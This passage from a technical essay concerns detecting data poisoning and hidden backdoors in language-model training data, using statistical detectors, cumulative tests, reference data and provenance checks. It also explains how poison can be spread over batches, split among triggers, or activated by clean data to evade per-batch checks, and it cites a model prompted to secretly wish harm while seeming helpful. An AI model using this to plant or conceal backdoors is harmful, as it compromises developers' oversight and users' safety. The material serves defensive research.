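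Suppose instructing a model to love owls would make each of 20,000 responses 5 percent more probable. For each record, $w_s$ is about 0.05, which is too small to notice or to mean anything by itself, but the total is about 1,000. In an ordinary dataset, the positive and negative values largely cancel, and the risk arises when they don't. Inspecting single records fails because the outcome depends on the total, and each record contributes only a tiny part of it.

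The account also explains subliminal learning, since a teacher with the instruction naturally writes responses that the instruction makes more probable. It predicts that training on the wrong subset of real data can have the same effect, even though nobody wrote the data with a hidden purpose. Aden-Ali and colleagues confirmed this with subsets of an ordinary preference dataset. According to the abstract of *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, models trained on such subsets acquired particular tastes, replied in a language absent from the data or took on a different persona, and the same subset affected models with different architectures. The slides suggest that single-response data is less susceptible because it is often less diverse than preference data.

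Every record in such a subset is genuine, so each would pass a check against the public original. The subset differs from the original only in which records are missing. A developer who holds the full original can compare the two by records and see that the delivery is a small, unexplained selection. The developer then has reason to ask for the selection rule, or to draw a random sample from the original instead.

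### Using the same quantity as a detector

Since $w_s$ is easy to compute, a defender can add it up too. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, tried this on stories and code that a biased model had written and filters had cleared of any mention of the group concerned. Their detector puts a sentence stating a suspected stereotype in front of the model and averages $w_s$ over the dataset. It does the same with 20 control sentences of the same form but neutral meaning, about volcanoes for example, and flags the dataset if

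$$z = \frac{\bar{w}_{\text{suspect}} - \mu_{\text{controls}}}{\sigma_{\text{controls}}} > 3$$

The controls are needed because any added sentence changes the probabilities somewhat. The detector flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It flagged all six datasets with a religious bias but only one of six with a gender bias, and did better on biases that had a stronger effect on the trained models. With only 12 neutral datasets, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 22 percent.

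Cho and colleagues call it a first-line signal. The defender has to guess the bias. The scoring model also has to match the one that generated the data, because a model from another family raised false alarms on neutral datasets.

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) used a related score that compares two descriptions of an assistant. On number sequences from a model that loved owls and one that loved trains, the score separated single sequences with an AUROC of 0.62, not much better than guessing. Summing the scores over 30 sequences raised the AUROC to 0.96, which is about what we would expect if the scores were independent and normally distributed. Under those assumptions, an AUROC of 0.62 corresponds to a gap of 0.43 standard deviations between the two groups, and summing 30 scores multiplies the gap by $\sqrt{30}$, which gives an AUROC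 of 0.95.

Dilution weakens this score, as it does other tests of a whole batch. The average of 200 such records alone would lie about six standard errors from normal, but mixed into 20,000 records, they would move the batch's average by only 0.6 standard errors. The defender should therefore compute the score separately for each supplier, source and cluster.

In a test closer to safety work, Amram prompted a model to secretly wish to harm the user but behave helpfully. The score distinguished this model from an ordinary one with an AUROC of 0.94, using 30 harmless-looking answers. GPT-4.1 had an AUROC of 0.48 when given the two candidate prompts and the same answers, and the model that wrote the answers had an AUROC of 0.36. The answers therefore contained evidence that neither model could use. But like Cho and colleagues' detector, the method can only choose between descriptions supplied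 to it.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, remove the need to guess. Ordinary training holds the instructions fixed and adjusts the parameters to make the data more probable. Their method, SALVE, holds the parameters fixed and searches for the instructions:

$$\min_s \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(y_i \mid x_i, s)$$

SALVE first finds a list of numbers that works as a system prompt, then has the model put that list into words, keeping the sentences that lower the loss. On number sequences from teacher models that favored a particular animal, 18 of the 20 prompts it recovered named the right animal. Seven methods that searched for the wording directly never recovered a prompt that did so. SALVE also worked on preference data with hidden sycophancy or misalignment. For almost all of the five models, at least one of three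 runs produced a prompt that revealed the trait, while prompts recovered from random samples of the same data revealed almost nothing.

For a defender, this is the most promising result in the area because the output is a sentence that a reviewer can read and test. But the wording can include invented details (one prompt about flattery also mentioned carbohydrates), and a single prompt tends to capture only a dataset's strongest effect, which in a real batch would usually be what the data was legitimately meant to teach. SALVE also recovered traits from data that had failed to change the student, so some correct findings would be harmless for the developer's own model. The main tests used general traits, so we don't yet know whether SALVE would recover a rule of the form "if Harbour Street, then no receipt".

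Other methods look for the trait in how training changes a model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that average gradients on some subliminal data correlated with the teacher's bias but internal activity did not, which suggests that screening by persona vectors may miss such data. Egan and colleagues fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and look for the most consistent change, reasoning that a hidden trait stays the same while skills vary by task. They recovered animal preferences without knowing what to look for. However, their method always returns some direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so a tester has to amplify that direction in the model and see whether a trait appears.

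### What is absent from the text and what is only overlooked

There is a limit to how well poison can hide. Consider two ways of producing a batch, one with the attacker and one without, and suppose the developer trains on the result in the same way. Then

$$\Pr(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{attacker}) - \Pr(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{no attacker}) \;\le\; \max_{\text{tests}}\,(T - F)$$

where $T$ and $F$ are the true and false positive rates of a test that judges whole batches. The reason is that training a model and checking it for the backdoor is itself such a test. Data that reliably plants a backdoor must therefore differ statistically from what the same source would have produced honestly. The signal in subliminal data and in *Phantom Transfer* is of this kind. Word counts, embeddings and judges miss it, and Amram's and SALVE's results show that better measurements can recover at least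 some similar signals. The inequality doesn't say which measurement to use, and it compares the batch with an honest twin that the defender rarely has.

The text doesn't show how it will affect a particular model or what its writer intended. The same number sequences can change a student that shares the teacher's base model and leave another untouched, so a defender couldn't predict the effect by comparing texts alone. An enthusiast could also write the same records about the kindly Terminator as an attacker would, and a model trained on them would become just as dangerous when told the year is 1984. Both sides of the inequality are then zero, and even a perfect comparison has nothing to find. Clean data from another delivery can also complete a backdoor that neither batch would create alone.

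*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) draws a similar division from experiments. In the tested setting, its detector found hidden preferences for particular words with an AUROC above 0.99 when those preferences were stored in the part of the model that handles vocabulary. The remaining risk comes from conditional behaviours stored deeper in the model, which is where a backdoor would be. The paper leaves those to provenance records and governance.

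## What if the poison is spread over many batches or is already in the reference data?

Checking each new batch against the reference data can miss a backdoor even if every comparison works as intended. Any one batch may contain too few poisoned records to stand out. The reference data may already contain earlier poison, which makes later poison look normal. Two batches may also together create a backdoor that neither would create alone.

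### Adding up evidence across batches

In the earlier word-count example, 1.5 percent of the responses in a batch of 50,000 records contained a product recommendation. A phrase that always came with the recommendation had to occur seven times before the defender could rule out coincidence. Now suppose an attacker puts only five records with the phrase and the recommendation into each of 50 weekly batches. The probability that all five records in a batch contain the recommendation by chance is $0.015^5$, or about $7.6 \times 10^{-10}$. This is well above the threshold of $10^{-12}$, so every batch passes. After a year the developer has 250 poisoned records. Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned records, so spreading them out does little to protect the model.

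A running total would catch the phrase in the second batch, when the count reaches ten and the probability of coincidence falls to $5.8 \times 10^{-19}$. To keep this total, the developer has to store the counts of pairs that don't look suspicious yet, which number at most 250 million per batch and take up a few gigabytes.

Testing the total again every week gives chance more opportunities to produce a false alarm. Sequential tests, which Abraham Wald developed for quality control in factories, allow for this. The developer compares two explanations of the records that contain the phrase. Either the phrase is unrelated to the recommendation, which then appears 1.5 percent of the time, or someone planted the link and it appears, say, half the time. Each record with the phrase changes a score by

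$$\ell = \begin{cases} \ln(0.5/0.015) = 3.51 & \text{if the response contains the recommendation} \\ \ln(0.5/0.985) = -0.68 & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

If the phrase is unrelated, the probability that the score ever passes $\ln(10^{12}) = 27.6$ is at most $10^{-12}$, however often the developer checks it. The score reaches 17.5 after five poisoned records and 35.1 after ten, so the alarm again goes off in the second batch.

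But an innocent history can hide a later attack. If the phrase has already occurred 100 times without the recommendation, its score is −68, and it would take 28 poisoned records to trigger the alarm. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, prevents this by never letting the score fall below zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ell_t)$$

Eight poisoned records are then enough, whatever came before. But a score that keeps restarting will eventually raise a false alarm by chance. Statisticians measure how often this happens by the average run length, the average number of observations before a false alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) explains that detecting real changes quickly means tolerating occasional false alarms. A developer can instead limit the probability of a false alarm ever occurring, but this often delays detection,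 according to *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026).

With a threshold of 27.6, a single pair goes at least $10^{12}$ observations on average before raising a false alarm. However, a record with 100 prompt features updates ten million pairs if there are 100,000 possible response features, so the whole search could raise a false alarm every 100,000 records, or once every two batches. Reducing this to one false alarm every 100 batches would raise the number of poisoned records needed for detection only from eight to nine.

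Cumulative charts are also more likely to raise false alarms about honest drift. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends them because charts that judge each sample separately are slow to detect small, lasting shifts, but honest training data is full of such shifts. Suppose each batch has 200 travel questions, and the share of answers recommending the product rises from 1.5 to 3 percent because the product suits travellers. One batch would then have six recommendations instead of three, which is only 1.7 standard deviations above normal. Fifty batches would have 300 instead of 150, which is 12 standard deviations above normal.

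The score above would miss this rise, because it tends to fall whenever fewer than about 16 percent of the responses contain the recommendation. It would also miss the earlier topic trigger, for which 250 of 2,000 responses (12.5 percent) had the payload. To catch broad triggers, the developer can run a second score that assumes a lower rate, but must accept more false alarms. Some newer methods, such as *E-detectors* (2022), limit false alarms without assuming a particular distribution for the data, but they can't tell a legitimate change from a planted one.

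An attacker can also divide the evidence among several triggers. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted three two-word names as triggers in models with two to three billion parameters, which learned to misclassify texts containing any of the names. Each trigger's success rate alongside the others was within two percentage points of its rate alone. Triggers with similar embeddings reinforced each other. In one model, half of a trigger worked 43 percent of the time when the model had learned only that trigger, but 71 percent when it had also learned similar ones.

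Each trigger kept its own 150 poisoned records, though, so word counts would find it as easily as if it were the only one. Sivapiromrat and colleagues did not test whether a fixed number of records could be divided among many triggers, which would hide them from word counts. Grouping similar phrases, as with synonyms, and counting the payload by itself, as with the "Sure" replies, would help here too.

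### Choosing the reference data

Every comparison with reference data depends on how old that data is. A rolling reference consists of the most recent batches, while a frozen reference never changes.

Suppose each week's batch has 40 questions about the Harbour Street branch, and an attacker alters four more answers every week. The table shows how much each batch differs from the previous one and from a frozen reference in which two of 40 answers waive the receipt.

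| Week | Answers that waive the receipt, of 40 | Change since the previous week, in standard errors | Change since the frozen reference, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 26 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| 9 | 38 | 1.5 | 8.0 |

If the poison is added gradually, a comparison with the previous week never finds anything unusual. A rolling reference would also miss a sudden change if the first poisoned batch slipped through, because the next batch would look just like it.

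A frozen reference doesn't absorb poison in this way, but it becomes outdated. If the developer started receiving Polish questions after freezing it, every later batch would raise the same alarms about Polish greetings. A developer can avoid many of these repeated alarms by keeping both references, along with a list of the changes reviewers have already explained.

- If an association is new compared with both references, it arrived in the current batch and needs an ordinary review.
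- If it is new only compared with the frozen reference, it arrived earlier. The developer should look for it in the list. If it isn't there, either someone missed it or it grew slowly, and the reviewer should read the relevant records from all the batches since the freeze.

The frozen reference will eventually need replacing. Waiting several months before adding a batch to it seems sensible, because evidence of tampering may emerge in the meantime. No published test seems to have compared these arrangements on planted poison.

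If the tampering came before the freeze, comparing with either reference won't help, but the defender can still search the reference data for pairs that occur together more often than chance predicts. Harbour Street would stand out there just as it did in the batch. The frozen reference is worth searching more thoroughly than any single batch, because every later comparison relies on it. Data from an unrelated supplier can serve as a further check, since the same attacker is less likely to have tampered with it.

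Security researchers encountered a similar problem with classifiers that need regular retraining. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes drift detectors from the previous two decades. Many of them monitor a model's error rate, but poisoned samples can have correct labels and so cause no errors. Others measure the distance between old and new data, but can miss a few poisoned samples among many clean new ones. Drift in the clean data may then trigger retraining on the poisoned samples too.

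The paper assumes that the current model is already poisoned, perhaps from an earlier retraining. Its method replaces some of a sample's features with values from other samples and measures how much the model's output changes. In one test on network traffic, the output changed by about 225 percent for poisoned samples, 150 percent for clean traffic from an application new to the model, and 25 to 75 percent for familiar traffic. An existing detector designed only for poison caught 96 percent of the poisoned samples but had an error rate of 72 percent on traffic from the new application. A detector designed only for drift could not separate drift from poison in Android apps.

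These were small classifiers of network traffic and apps, so the numbers don't apply to language models. But the results support testing for tampering separately from novelty. If a language model has already trained on earlier batches, an auditor can test the suspected phrase on that model.

### Batches that are harmless on their own

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that clean data can activate poison that has little or no effect by itself. In their main experiment, they made the poisoned records by telling the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and having it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. These lists contained no German. They made the clean records with the same model, without the instruction, for users with other names or no name.

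They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model. A copy trained on 5,000 poisoned records never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean records, the model answered in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to no others. The extra training steps don't explain this, because training for as long on the 5,000 poisoned records alone produced no German. Even with 100,000 poisoned records and no clean ones, the model answered in German at most 4 percent of the time.

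Similar effects appeared in other settings, including some in which no model wrote the poisoned responses.

| Poisoned data | Behaviour measured when the trigger is present | Model | Poison alone | With matching clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 number lists | Answers in German | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 72.0% |
| 15,000 number lists | Answers in German | Gemma-3-4b-it | 0% | 98.7% |
| 600 outdated bird names | Answers like someone from the 19th century | Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% |
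| Answers that cheat a task's grading rule | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| 500 digits with a white patch, labelled 7 | Reads other patched digits as 7 | Small image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The bird result may be inflated, because a language model judged the answers, and a person who checked a sample of Gemma's positive results found a coherent 19th-century persona in only 55.5 percent of them. The misalignment result is smaller but more worrying, since the trigger was an instruction that developers might use for safety. They would use it to ask openly for the cheating during training, so that the model won't cheat without it. With the same instruction, the untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3 percent of the time.

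Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned records, the name Michael always appears together with the task of continuing numbers, so either could be responsible for the German influence. The task is a much larger part of the record than the name, and training attributes the influence mostly to the task. It therefore has no effect in ordinary conversation. Clean records contain the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the explanation. If there are $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean records, the share of the trait that appears in conversation with the trigger is

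$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1, and $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With the paper's values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the result for 5,000 poisoned records is 3 percent without clean data and 76 percent with 100,000 perfectly matched clean records. These constants were chosen to illustrate the shape of the curve, so the second result's closeness to the measured 72 percent is not strong evidence for the formula. The formula also doesn't explain why Gemma learned the German backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned records without any clean data.

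It does correctly predict that unrelated clean data won't help. When general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, the German answers disappeared. Removing the names from the records had the same effect. The backdoor also required a minimum number of poisoned records. With 100,000 clean records, Qwen learned nothing from 400 poisoned ones but began to learn from about 500. Unlike the simple backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, this one could fail when the poison was spread thinly. With 500 poisoned records, it never appeared at minibatch sizes of 64 or less, where most minibatches contained no poison.

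These results undermine the practice of clearing batches separately. A trial model trained on only the poisoned batch or only the clean batch would look normal. A better trial mixes the suspicious records with clean records for the same task, in several proportions. When Clarke and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 records, the rate of German answers was zero with all-clean or all-poisoned data and peaked at 58.7 percent with 30 percent poison. When the experiment was repeated, the rate at that mixture was only 36.7 percent, so one trial per mixture may not be enough.

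Word counts can have the same blind spot. If the bird data arrives as a separate batch, every prompt contains "Michael" and every response contains an outdated bird name. Pointwise mutual information is then zero, because the name cannot make the outdated words more common than they already are. After the developer adds 20,000 records with other names and current bird names, the score rises to $\log_2(20{,}600/600)$, or 5.1 bits. The model learns the backdoor from the contrast between these records and the bird data, and the same contrast makes the association measurable. Developers should therefore search for associations in the whole dataset they are about to train on, as well as in each batch. Even this search would find no German in the German number lists, so the defender would need one of the methods that look for hidden traits.

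Clarke and colleagues mixed all the data in a single training set, so their result applies most directly to a developer who checks deliveries one at a time and then pools them. Nobody has shown whether the effect also occurs when a model trains on one delivery after another. The language models were also small, and nearly all the experiments trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

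### Keeping records that an attacker can't alter

A check of the whole training set is useful only if the developer knows exactly what is in it. The comparison also assumes that nobody has altered the reference data since the last check. Developers can test this with hashes, the short fingerprints that record-by-record comparison already uses. Changing a single character in a record changes its hash, so the developer can find altered records by recomputing the hashes of the frozen reference and comparing them with the stored ones. Matching hashes show only that the data hasn't changed, so poison that was there from the start will pass.

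An insider who can edit both the data and the stored hashes could cover up a change. *AI Integrity* therefore recommends write-once storage, which lets people read a file but not overwrite it, and a rule that more than one person must approve any change to a dataset. It also recommends keeping copies in different places and checking their hashes regularly. These measures slow ordinary work, which, according to the report, discourages companies from adopting them.

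Legitimate processing changes hashes too. If a script removes extra spaces from every record, a record-by-record comparison may flag the whole dataset as changed. If the developer logs every transformation, they can rerun the same version of the script on the stored originals and compare the output with the processed dataset. Any record that still differs contains a change that isn't accounted for in the log.

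Knowing which model wrote a synthetic record matters most when that model is the one being trained. *AI Integrity* advises particular care with such data because of subliminal learning. Forethought raises a related concern that someone with access to the model midway through training might be able to generate harmless-looking data that changes it in a chosen way. It suggests that a company add data generated midway through training only after tracking and vetting its origin.

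*AI Integrity* recommends checking a filter with planted test records, and these can also test a running total. The developer could plant a few linked records in copies of several successive batches, with too few in any one batch to raise an alarm. The developer has to keep these copies out of training.

How much a dataset comparison can achieve depends on which of these records a company keeps. Forethought distinguishes three situations.

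- In Plan A, the company keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data, audits the finished model and prevents anyone from swapping the deployed model for another. It can compare all the data before training and return to it if an audit finds something suspicious.
- In Plan B, the company audits the model and prevents swaps but doesn't track all the data. A comparison then covers only the data the company knows about, and an insider could add other records.
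- In Plan C, the company only audits the model. An attacker could replace the deployed model with a backdoored one, and the training data would contain no trace of it.

In January 2026, Forethought suspected that the leading companies were in Plan C. It expected Plan B to be inadequate in the long run, but thought companies would more likely than not adopt Plan A before data poisoning could become catastrophic. It argued that by then AI could do much of the engineering work needed to track the data.

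Even a complete record doesn't prove that the company trained on the data listed in it. In *Pots*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) propose a check called Proof-of-Training-Steps, in which an auditor repeats individual training steps.

1. The trainer and the auditor start from the same saved weights.
2. The trainer performs one step, then reports the new weights, the minibatch and the settings.
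3. The auditor repeats the step with the declared minibatch but updates only the last layer, or the last few layers.
4. The auditor measures the distance between the two versions of those layers and rejects the step if it is larger than the variation between honest runs.

Updating only the last layers made the check up to three times faster than the training step. In tests on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, the trainer declared clean data but used poisoned data. For three of the models, checking the last layer alone was enough to detect the switch when about 10 percent of the minibatch was poisoned. For Llama-3.2-1B, at least 50 percent had to be poisoned, although a single step with 10 percent poison could make that model refuse 56 percent of harmless requests containing the trigger. Checking a few more layers made the switch detectable at 10 percent for this model too.

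The method needs identical hardware for the trainer and the auditor, and it doesn't suit the common kind of fine-tuning that leaves the last layer unchanged. It also can't detect poison in the declared data, because honestly repeating a step on a poisoned minibatch gives the same weights, and the step passes. A dataset diff covers that case, leaving the training check to cover data that someone substitutes afterwards. It is uncertain whether the check could detect very sparse substitutions, since replacing one record in a minibatch of 128 would poison 0.8 percent of it, less than a tenth of the lowest level Seddik and colleagues tested.
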